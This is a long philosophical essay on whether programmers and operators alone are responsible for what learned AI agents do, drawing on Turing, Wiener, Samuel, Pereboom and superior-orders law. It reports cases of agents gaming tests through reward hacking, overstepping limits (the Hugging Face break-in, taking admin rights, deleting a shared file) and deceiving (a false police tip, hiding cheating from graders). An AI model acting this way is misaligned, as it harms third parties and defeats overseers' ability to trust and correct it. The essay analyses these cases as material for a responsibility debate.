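# Are only programmers and operators responsible for what AI agents do?

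## The argument that only programmers and operators are responsible

AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and spending money. Sometimes they cause harm, for example by deleting a company's records or giving a customer false advice about a refund. According to an old and popular argument, the people who program and operate a machine bear all the moral responsibility for what it does, because the machine only follows instructions and understands nothing. This "instruction argument" was developed for programs that engineers wrote by hand. Today's agents learn their behaviour from data and take their tasks in ordinary language, which makes the argument harder to assess.

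*AI and Moral Responsibility*, an October 2021 essay on AI Futures, the blog of a research programme at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, gives a plain modern version of the argument. Its example is the author's robot vacuum cleaner, which keeps a map of the flat, senses obstacles and gets over a high threshold by approaching it at an angle. The essay accepts that the vacuum cleaner is an autonomous agent, since it acts, has something close enough to beliefs and has instructions that set it going. But the essay says it "doesn't understand anything". It cleans by following step-by-step instructions, and the only problems it can solve are physical obstacles.

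By contrast, when a friend, Alex, advises Robin to get vaccinated to protect people who can't have the vaccine, Robin understands that the aim is to slow the spread of a disease. Robin can therefore work out when the advice does not apply, such as when the vaccine does nothing to stop transmission, without Alex having to list the exceptions. For the author, this grasp of moral reasons is part of what makes Robin a moral agent, a being that can be morally responsible for what it does. The other part is the ability to reflect on one's own attitudes and to endorse or change them. The author's rabbit, Chomska, is far cleverer than the vacuum cleaner but still does not qualify. Dogs do not qualify either, and although people may put down an aggressive dog to keep others safe, they do not mean it as punishment. On this view, machines are a long way from moral agency.

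On this view, accountability shifts entirely to developers, technicians and buyers, much as it shifted when elevators lost their human operators. The motive is practical. In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS falsely accused up to 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. Many lost their homes, and on this account the officials in charge hid behind the system. Jan Wasserziehr's more recent *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* similarly warns that AI is a tool built by people with interests, and that the more we humanise it, the more easily its makers dodge responsibility. This is a good reason to look hard for responsible people whenever a machine does damage, but it doesn't show that we will always find them.

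### Machines as tools

The argument rests on a wider view called the instrumental theory, which holds that machines are tools people use for ends they choose, so the credit or blame for what happens through them belongs to people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, state this as a rule that the operator is responsible for the result when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer may be when it doesn't. For example, a driver who runs a red light in a sound car is responsible for doing so, but the carmaker is responsible for badly fitted brakes.

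Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, extends the view to sophisticated software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), she argues that programs carry the intentions of their designers and users, and that computers would do nothing unless people built them, installed them and gave them input. In her view, treating the computer as an independent moral agent separates it from all this human activity.

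The two-part rule depends heavily on having a specification. For brakes, a document sets out how they should perform, and an engineer can check the car against it. For an AI agent that handles a stranger's email, there may be no specification detailed enough to settle whether a particular message was the product working or failing. Leibo and colleagues have a different doubt, which is that an autonomous agent may have no human operator, and its "manufacturer" may be a scattered group of contributors whom no one can identify.

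### The four premises

Set out in steps, the instruction argument has four premises:

1. A machine does only what people have instructed it to do.
2. A machine does not understand what it does.
3. Whatever only follows instructions, or does not understand what it does, is not morally responsible for it.
4. If the machine is not responsible, its programmers and operators bear all the responsibility.

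It follows that programmers and operators bear all the responsibility for what the machine does.

Premise 3 contains two principles, so there are two ways to conclude that the machine is not responsible. The instruction route combines premise 1 with the principle that mere instruction-followers are not responsible. The understanding route combines premise 2 with the principle that beings without understanding are not responsible. Each works without the other. Nobody programmed Chomska, and she does plenty that no one told her to do, so the instruction route doesn't apply to her, but she is still not to blame because she can't grasp moral reasons. A bookkeeper who enters false figures on her employer's orders understands exactly what she is doing, so only the orders could excuse her.

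The two premises are easy to confuse, and as a result people offer evidence against the wrong one. If an agent does something that nobody told it to do, that counts against premise 1 but not premise 2, because a system can surprise its makers without understanding anything. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener were already arguing about such surprises in 1960. If tests show that a language model grasps the purpose behind a request, that bears on premise 2, but the model might still do only what people instruct it to do. Anyone who wants to show that a machine is responsible has to rebut both premises.

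Some of the objections to machine responsibility collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follow one of the two routes. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä offer a refined form of the instruction route, arguing that a robot owes its capacities to engineering and programming, and that this undermines the autonomy a moral agent needs. Bernd Stahl takes the understanding route, arguing that computers do not grasp the meaning of the information they process because they have no part in the way of life that gives moral statements their meaning. Other objections would stand even if premises 1 and 2 were both false. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they feel nothing, and Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro object that what cannot suffer cannot be punished. So the conclusion that machines are not responsible does not rest on the instruction argument alone. According to the encyclopedia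 entry, as revised in 2023, most philosophers accepted that conclusion for the computers of the day.

Premise 4 is another matter, because the claim that the machine is not responsible leaves open who else is responsible and whether anyone is. When lightning burns down a barn, the lightning is not responsible, and usually no one else is either. When a machine causes harm, its programmers and operators may bear all the responsibility, or they may share it with a user who gave a reckless order or an intruder who tampered with the system. Or there may be a responsibility gap, in which the harm calls for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines produce such gaps. The AI Futures essay tries to rule them out by claiming that no gap follows as long as the machine is not a moral agent, but that claim is very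 nearly premise 4 itself.

Even with hand-written software, it can be hard to trace responsibility from a machine to particular people. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nobody thinks the machine was to blame, but Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. The software had errors, but there was also poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures alone might have killed nobody. The case shows that "its programmers and operators" can refer to many people who each contributed a little. It does not show that no one was responsible, since many people could have acted differently.

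Premise 4 also treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so that if the machine's share is zero, the people's shares must add up to one hundred per cent. Responsibility does not generally work that way. Two people who together push a stranger's car into a river can each be fully to blame, and a person who pays a thug to break a window is no less guilty because the thug is guilty too. The shares can total less than one hundred per cent, which is a problem for premise 4. They can also total more, in which case holding a machine responsible would not by itself excuse the officials in Michigan.

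### What responsibility requires

Being morally responsible for something takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch. If she had no reason to expect the explosion, she may well not be to blame for it, even though she caused it.

Most accounts of responsibility share three conditions. The person has to be causally connected to the outcome and have some control over it. She has to know, or be able to know, what her action might lead to. And she has to act freely, without coercion or outside forces that fully determine what she does. Philosophers dispute the last condition more than the others. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they act as they choose and nobody compels them, even if their choices have causes stretching back before their birth. If compatibilists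 are right, showing that a machine's behaviour has causes in its programming is not enough to show that the machine isn't responsible. One would also have to show that those causes are of a kind that rules out responsibility.

According to premise 1, in effect, the machine lacks control and freedom of its own, and according to premise 2 it lacks the relevant knowledge. Control, freedom and knowledge are conditions for people's responsibility too, so premise 4 holds in a given case only if the programmers and operators meet them.

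Programmers may finish their work months before the harm occurs, but two ideas explain how they could still be responsible for it. Carolina Sartorio has formulated the principle that most people seem to rely on. If someone is responsible for one thing, and that thing causes another, then she is also responsible for the second, provided that she meets the knowledge condition. A programmer is responsible for writing the program, so whether she is responsible for what it later does depends on whether she foresaw it, or could and should have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a related idea, "tracing", for cases in which a person fails a condition at the time of the event but met it at some suitable earlier time. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it leaves the road, but we trace her responsibility back to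 when she set out exhausted and still had control. Both ideas will be hardest to apply when machines surprise their makers, because it is then hard to establish that the makers met the knowledge condition.

"Responsible" also has several senses, and people can agree about a case in one sense while disagreeing in another. In a hypothetical café, a cook named Nadia bakes a cake with ground walnuts and leaves the nuts off the label. A customer with an allergy eats a slice and ends up in hospital. Paul, the café's owner, was away that week.

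Attributability is the kind of responsibility an agent has when an act expresses its own judgment or character. If Nadia skipped the label because she thinks allergies are a fad, the omission is attributable to her, since it reflects what she takes seriously. If a supplier had sold her the walnuts in a bag marked oat flour, we would learn nothing about her from the missing label. Answerability means that others can ask an agent for reasons and are owed an answer. The customer can ask Nadia why the label was wrong, and Nadia owes her a reply even if the bag was mismarked and the reply will clear her. The customer can also ask Paul how his café checks its labels.

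Blameworthiness goes further, because a blameworthy person deserves resentment, blame or punishment. Nadia deserves blame if she knew about the nuts and didn't bother to write them down, but much less if it was her first morning and nobody had told her that labels were her job. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. Paul may have to pay the hospital bill even though he was away and ran the place carefully, because many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs that their employees do at work.

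Philosophers do not entirely agree on the labels for kinds of responsibility. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, which includes blameworthiness. Holding people accountable involves making demands on them and treating them worse when they fall short, which raises questions of fairness. David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind, though other philosophers use the word for something closer to attributability. Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone accountable. Attributionists hold that if an act reflects someone's judgments about what matters, that is enough to hold her accountable for it, whatever made her that way. Their critics require more, such as the ability to recognise the moral reasons against the act.

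In the instruction argument, "the machine is not responsible" can mean several things. It is most plausible as a claim about blameworthiness, because it is hard to see what a machine could do to deserve resentment. It is less obvious as a claim about attributability if a machine turns out to have stable dispositions that nobody wrote into it. Premise 4 is ambiguous in the same way. Paul's case shows that people can bear the whole legal liability for a harm when they deserve little or no blame for it. A rule that developers and operators always pay might therefore be a good rule even if they are not always at fault.

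### How a learned agent is made

The vacuum cleaner fits the instruction argument because, in the essay's description, someone wrote the steps it follows. A learned agent is an AI system that learns its behaviour through training and takes actions to carry out tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the models at the core of such systems learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions".

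An AI agent is usually built around a language model, a neural network made up of simple processing units in layers. The strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer's software feeds the model a vast amount of text and has it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After many rounds, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the algorithm, but not the weights, and nobody writes a rule for a task such as replying to a letter of complaint.

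A model fresh from pretraining is not much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. The developer therefore trains it to follow instructions, using examples of requests paired with good responses, which adjusts its weights until similar responses become likely. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, people or other programs score the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a coding task, the score may simply be whether the finished program passes its tests. Such a score rewards the result, so the model may reach it by steps that no one prescribed or foresaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to these later stages of training, and to extra computing power at the time of use, more than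 to model size alone.

Developers do write down some of what they want from a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It reads more like guidance for a new colleague than like a program. It generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and explains that by helpfulness Anthropic does not mean "naive instruction-following". It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so it is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for but does not prove that Anthropic succeeds. This differs from ordinary programming, because a computer executes a line of code as written, mistakes included, while a sentence in a training document only influences what the model becomes.

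Tools turn the model into an agent. The software around the model gives it a list of possible actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. The model names one in its output, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then names the next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it, and a ten-word request can lead to hundreds of steps.

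The developer, the organisation that trains the model, takes the programmer's place in this argument. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work in a product or task; statutes often use the word "deployer". The user gives the agent a task through the operator's product. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* names the same three parties as Claude's "principals", those on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

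Suppose a travel company, the operator, builds a booking assistant on another firm's model. The model's developer has trained it to be helpful and careful, and the travel company instructs it to stay within the customer's budget and use approved airlines. A customer asks to get to Lisbon by Friday as cheaply as possible, and the agent buys a ticket with an overnight layover at an airport that closes at midnight. All three parties gave instructions, at different times and in very different detail. The purchase broke none of them, but nobody had told the agent to buy that ticket. The roles can also overlap. A developer that sells its own assistant is also an operator, and a hobbyist who runs an agent on her own laptop is both operator and user. The instruction argument does not consider the user separately, although the customer in this example chose the task.

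## Whether a learned agent does only what it is told

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated ideas about the engine, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Premise 1 of the instruction argument, that a machine does only what people have instructed it to do, is more or less the same claim, though Lovelace was writing about mathematics and not about blame.

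Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. If she meant that machines can never surprise us, he thought she was wrong, because they surprised him all the time. He rarely worked out in advance exactly what a machine would do, and he thought it a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees all its consequences. This does little to weaken premise 1. A pocket calculator that multiplies two eight-digit numbers still does exactly what its user told it to do, even though the user could not have guessed the result.

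Turing gave a stronger reply near the end of the paper. He proposed building something like a child's mind and teaching it, so that nobody would have to program in everything an adult knows. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. When a machine has learned its behaviour this way, it is not obvious which orders it is carrying out.

### The checkers program

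By 1960, Arthur Samuel at IBM had written a program that played checkers and got better with practice. In May of that year, Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence was checkers-playing machines.

A simple game-playing machine gives each possible move a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and plays the move with the highest score. Each x measures a feature of the resulting position, such as how many pieces ahead the machine is or how freely its pieces can move, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and continues playing with those weights.

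Suppose move A leaves the machine one piece ahead with two free moves, while move B leaves it level on pieces with four free moves. If a piece has a weight of 3 and a free move has a weight of 1, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so the machine plays A. If some hours of practice then shift the weights to 2 and 1.5, without anyone changing the program, A still scores 5 but B scores 6, so the machine plays B.

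According to Wiener, such a machine could clearly outplay its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He granted that its set of features was fixed, but he saw originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted those features. He concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He also worried that machines may work so fast that people understand what they are doing only after they have finished, when it is too late to step in. He therefore argued that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

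Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, barring rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

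The two men may have agreed about how the program worked. Samuel chose the features and the rule for changing the weights, and the games it played determined what the weights became. The dispute is over whether writing a machine's rules amounts to telling it to do whatever follows from them. Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people leaves out the possibility that the program is entirely mechanical and yet nobody told it to value free moves over pieces.

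Premise 1 can therefore mean two things. On a wide reading, everything a machine does results from what people put into it and what it has encountered since. That is hard to deny, but it does little to support the instruction argument, because everything an adult does likewise results from heredity, upbringing and circumstances. On a narrow reading, people told the machine to do the particular thing it did, as an employer might tell a bookkeeper to enter false figures. The argument depends on the narrow reading. It is natural to look past whoever carried out a harmful act and hold the person who ordered that very act responsible, but we would want to know a lot more before blaming someone who only started a process that ended in the act.

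### Code, training objectives and requests

People give a learned agent three very different kinds of "instructions": computer code, a training objective and requests in ordinary language. For each, we can ask whether it determines what the agent does, so that someone who knew the instruction and the circumstances could predict the act.

The code determines a lot about how an agent runs, but little that matters for responsibility. It specifies how the computer uses the input and the model's weights to calculate probabilities for the next piece of text. The same code can run a careful agent or a reckless one, depending on the weights. The software also usually picks each piece of text at random according to the probabilities, so an agent with the same weights may respond to the same request by doing different things on different days. The code does set some limits. For example, an agent without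 an email tool has no straightforward way to send email. But a programmer can't tell from reading the code whether the agent will tell a customer the truth.

A training objective is a rule for scoring the model's attempts. It doesn't tell the model to do anything, and different dispositions can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that went for the coin and an agent that simply ran to the right would have scored equally well. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran past it. Similarly, a system built to detect pneumonia on X-rays learned to recognise which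 hospital took the picture.

That leaves requests in ordinary language. Suppose an online bookshop has a program that calculates the price of an order and a test that checks the program. Three £10 books with a 10% discount should come to £27, but the program ignores the discount and returns £30, so the test fails. A programmer tells her agent, "Get this test to pass." The agent could repair the program to apply the discount. It could edit the test to expect £30. Or it could add a line to the program that returns £27 whenever someone orders exactly three £10 books. All three changes make the test pass, but only the repair corrects the shop's prices. Editing the test leaves the shop overcharging customers, and adding the line corrects the price only for orders of exactly three £10 books.

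The programmer's sentence does not distinguish the repair from unwanted solutions, so she relies on the agent to see what the test is for. Researchers call the unwanted solutions "reward hacking", which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The programmer could add that the agent must not touch the test or write special cases, but she can only forbid the tricks she has thought of. Efroni built tasks containing detectable hacks partly to find out whether a warning in the prompt can also prevent exploits it does not cover.

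In a July 2026 test, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen live web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model found a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page gave no description. Police said the tip went into spam and never reached investigators, and they criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report it.

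Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the episode among unintended actions by the company's models. Nobody told the model to lie to the police, but it isn't clear that the model disobeyed anyone either. Filling in the form is the sort of task a visitor might carry out on that page, and the instructions left the model to interpret whether a false tip counts as "destructive".

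### The same request, different conduct

Different agents can respond very differently to the same request, so the request alone does not determine what an agent does. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worst at 62.8%, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

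The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best on the same set of tasks. The difference must come from the models and the software around them, and so in large part from training. Google presumably didn't want either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 Neon to cheat, so it would be odd to explain Flash's higher rate by saying that Google told it to. These percentages are averages over all the scenarios, so they don't show how much a single model varies when it gets the same request twice.

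There is better evidence that the same agent's conduct depends on more than the request. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Outside the laboratory, an agent could copy a cheat from another company's agent, in which case neither its own developer nor its operator would have supplied the idea.

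Agents sometimes also do what people have told them not to do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model in its tests goes outside the permitted scope or takes an action the rules explicitly prohibit. Its testers did not prompt any of the models to cheat. They treat their results as lower-bound estimates because their automated monitor may miss some cheating.

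Højmark and colleagues of Apollo Research and OpenAI looked at where such behaviour might come from. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the automated grader to score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart by their behaviour.

To test whether a model follows its developers or its grader, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to get the task done. The first copy should keep the promise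 more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 24% of the time. At a late stage the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late-stage model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. In a separate experiment, deliberately training the open model gpt-oss-120b in reward hacking raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

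This is a problem for the narrow reading of premise 1. The late model gave less weight to what the developers were said to want than to what the grader was said to reward, and this priority seems to have developed during training. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but the model finds information about a grader that rewards even numbers and disregards the user. These were unfinished models without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied by task, so we can't assume that a commercial product would behave the same way. But the experiment shows that training can produce a general disposition that conflicts with what the developers want.

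### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a security flaw in software and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only for set tasks inside a closed test environment, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them.

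OpenAI's staff had switched off several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The classifiers that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's public products were not running. The models were also less likely than usual to refuse such requests, and they ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers get. The model mainly involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

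Some of the causes arose earlier. In its later technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these tasks were a major reason the agents went beyond what they were allowed to do. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, which was supposed to re-create a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it. The copy earned a good score, so training reinforced the copying. In late June, before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

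OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. It had earlier described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

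These statements are about what people intended, and legal intent usually means people's intent too. It is harder to say what the models intended. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had at times tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and had been highly explicit about this in their written reasoning. That doesn't show they were to blame, because blame also depends on whether they understood what was wrong with it. But OpenAI had asked for neither the concealment nor the break-in.

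Wiener's point about speed also applies. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. The people in charge could have prevented the episode, or perhaps cut it short, but they could not approve or veto the steps as the agents took them.

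### What people still choose

Someone who agrees with Samuel can reasonably reply that people still chose the objective and the setting. OpenAI's staff picked the tasks, including some that may be impossible, wrote the scoring rules and turned off the safeguards. Anthropic's staff sent a model to live websites with an incomplete list of prohibitions. If they had chosen differently, the break-in and the false tip would probably not have happened.

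There is evidence for this reply, and it suggests that developers can do a great deal about their agents' conduct. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. So instructions have a large effect on what agents do, even if they don't fully determine it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

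Sometimes an agent that seems to disobey is following a badly chosen instruction. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent was told to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test copy of a social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed it. Nobody wanted the agent to do that, but someone had demanded a result it could not produce with the tools it was permitted to use. Here Samuel could fairly say that the intention was the programmer's and that the agent only filled in the steps.

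The other cases fit his account less well. A subsidiary intention ought to serve the intention it derives from, as when a booking agent compares fares in order to get a customer to Lisbon. OpenAI gave its models the goal of producing a correct answer in order to find out whether they could exploit flaws by themselves. The break-in served that goal but defeated OpenAI's purpose, because stolen answers make that ability impossible to measure.

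Samuel's defender may answer that the machine pursued the goal people gave it, and that they should have given it a better one. That would be true of the time stamp and perhaps of the break-in, but not of the agent in the video game. Its developers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to run to the right, a goal they had neither intended nor specified.

So the reply shows that people had a lot of control over how likely the harm was, but not that they told the agents to do it. They may still be responsible, just as a dog owner who leaves the gate open can be responsible when her dog gets out and bites a cyclist. Her responsibility depends on what she knew about the dog and the gate, and on what she could reasonably have done. If developers and operators are responsible on the same basis, we have to look in each case at what they could foresee and prevent,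 most of which would be unnecessary if they had ordered the harm. There may be cases in which no one could have foreseen enough.

Sometimes a person or company does order what the agent does. If a company tells its agent to write to every customer, falsely, that their warranty has expired, and the agent sends the letters, premise 1 is true of what the agent did, regardless of how it was trained.

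## Whether following instructions excuses the one who follows them

Suppose an employee, instead of an AI agent, sends the letters telling customers that their warranties have expired. She knows that this is false and that customers will pay for repairs they should get for free. We would blame both her and the manager who told her to do it. So the first half of premise 3, that whatever only follows instructions is not responsible for what it does, is false as a general rule about people. But some people who follow instructions do have an excuse, and lawyers have thought hardest about which ones in the case of soldiers.

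### Superior orders

A soldier on trial for a war crime may plead "superior orders", meaning that a commander ordered the act and should answer for it instead. The tribunal that tried the leaders of Nazi Germany at Nuremberg rejected this defence. It wrote in its 1946 judgment that Hitler could not have waged his war alone, and that the statesmen, officers and businessmen who helped him were not innocent "if they were aware of what they were doing" (quoted in Vallini, 2026, *Guidance orders, coercive orders*).

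Vallini, a professor of criminal law at Pisa, distinguishes justifying an act, which makes it lawful, from excusing the person who did it, which spares them punishment even though the act is still wrong. He argues that an order to commit a crime can never justify the crime. Otherwise, a woman who killed a soldier to stop him from carrying out an order to rape her would be resisting a lawful act, and a court could convict her of murder. At most, then, the order excuses the soldier, which does not reduce the guilt of the commander who gave it.

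In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim. Many were coming home from work and did not know that a curfew had begun that day. The policemen had orders to shoot anyone who broke it, but an Israeli military court convicted several of them. The court accepted that soldiers must normally obey orders. But it held that a manifestly unlawful order has, in effect, a black flag flying over it, which a soldier can see without legal training.

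The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar limit. Under Article 33, following an order relieves a person of responsibility only if they had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Judges have hardly tested the article. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the court first engaged with the defence on page 815 of an 822-page judgment.

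Someone who follows an order may be excused because of what he doesn't know, rather than because he was ordered. In one of Vallini's examples, a pilot bombs what his commander has told him is a missile depot. Only civilians live there, but the pilot has no way to tell. He is not guilty, because he does not know what he is bombing. If he had known about the civilians, he would have had no excuse, even though he would have been obeying the same order.

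Duress is a different defense, but it does not require an order either. The Rome Statute excuses someone who acts under a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, provided that she acts reasonably to avoid the threat and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she avoids. The threat can come from a stranger with a gun as well as from a superior.

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of international law, argued in 1965 that a criminal order matters only when it gives rise to a mistake or to duress. Vallini thinks orders matter slightly more than that, because armies drill soldiers to obey at once, and a soldier under that kind of pressure may barely stop to think. Such a soldier is perhaps the closest human parallel to a language model trained to follow instructions. But this excuse does not cover manifestly unlawful orders, so it assumes that the soldier can recognise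 them.

An agent that sends the false warranty letters is not acting under a threat of death or injury. Its only possible excuse is that it did not understand that the letters were false or that deceiving customers is wrong. That excuse is premise 2, the claim that machines do not understand what they do, so the argument from instructions depends on the argument from understanding. An agent that understood neither point would be just as innocent if it had sent the letters without being asked, and the instruction would not excuse an agent that understood both.

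### Machines that people build to obey

On a stronger version of the argument from instructions, even a machine that understood everything would not be responsible, because its acts trace back to the people who gave it its dispositions. A soldier, by contrast, has a character of his own before anyone gives him an order.

Philosophers have examined this idea through stories about manipulated people. In Derk Pereboom's "four-case argument", a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum thinks it over first, he is generally able to let moral reasons guide him, and no irresistible desire drives him. The cases differ only in why he reasons so selfishly:

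1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly when he is an adult.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would reason this way and decide to kill White.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

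Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that it can't matter whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing, so Plum isn't responsible in the second case either. He thinks replacing the neuroscientists with parents changes nothing important, nor does replacing the parents with ordinary causes. He concludes that if earlier events determine everything we do, nobody is responsible for anything in the sense of deserving blame.

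Alfred Mele's "zygote" case raises a similar challenge. Diana knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws. She uses this knowledge to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates carefully, judges that a certain act is best and does it, exactly as she planned. Ernie seems to be in control of himself, but it is hard not to think that the act is really Diana's.

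Neither story supports the instruction argument as it stands. If Pereboom is right and our world works as in his fourth case, then programmers and operators are not to blame for anything either. Someone who wants to excuse machines but not people has to find a difference between being designed and being born that affects blame.

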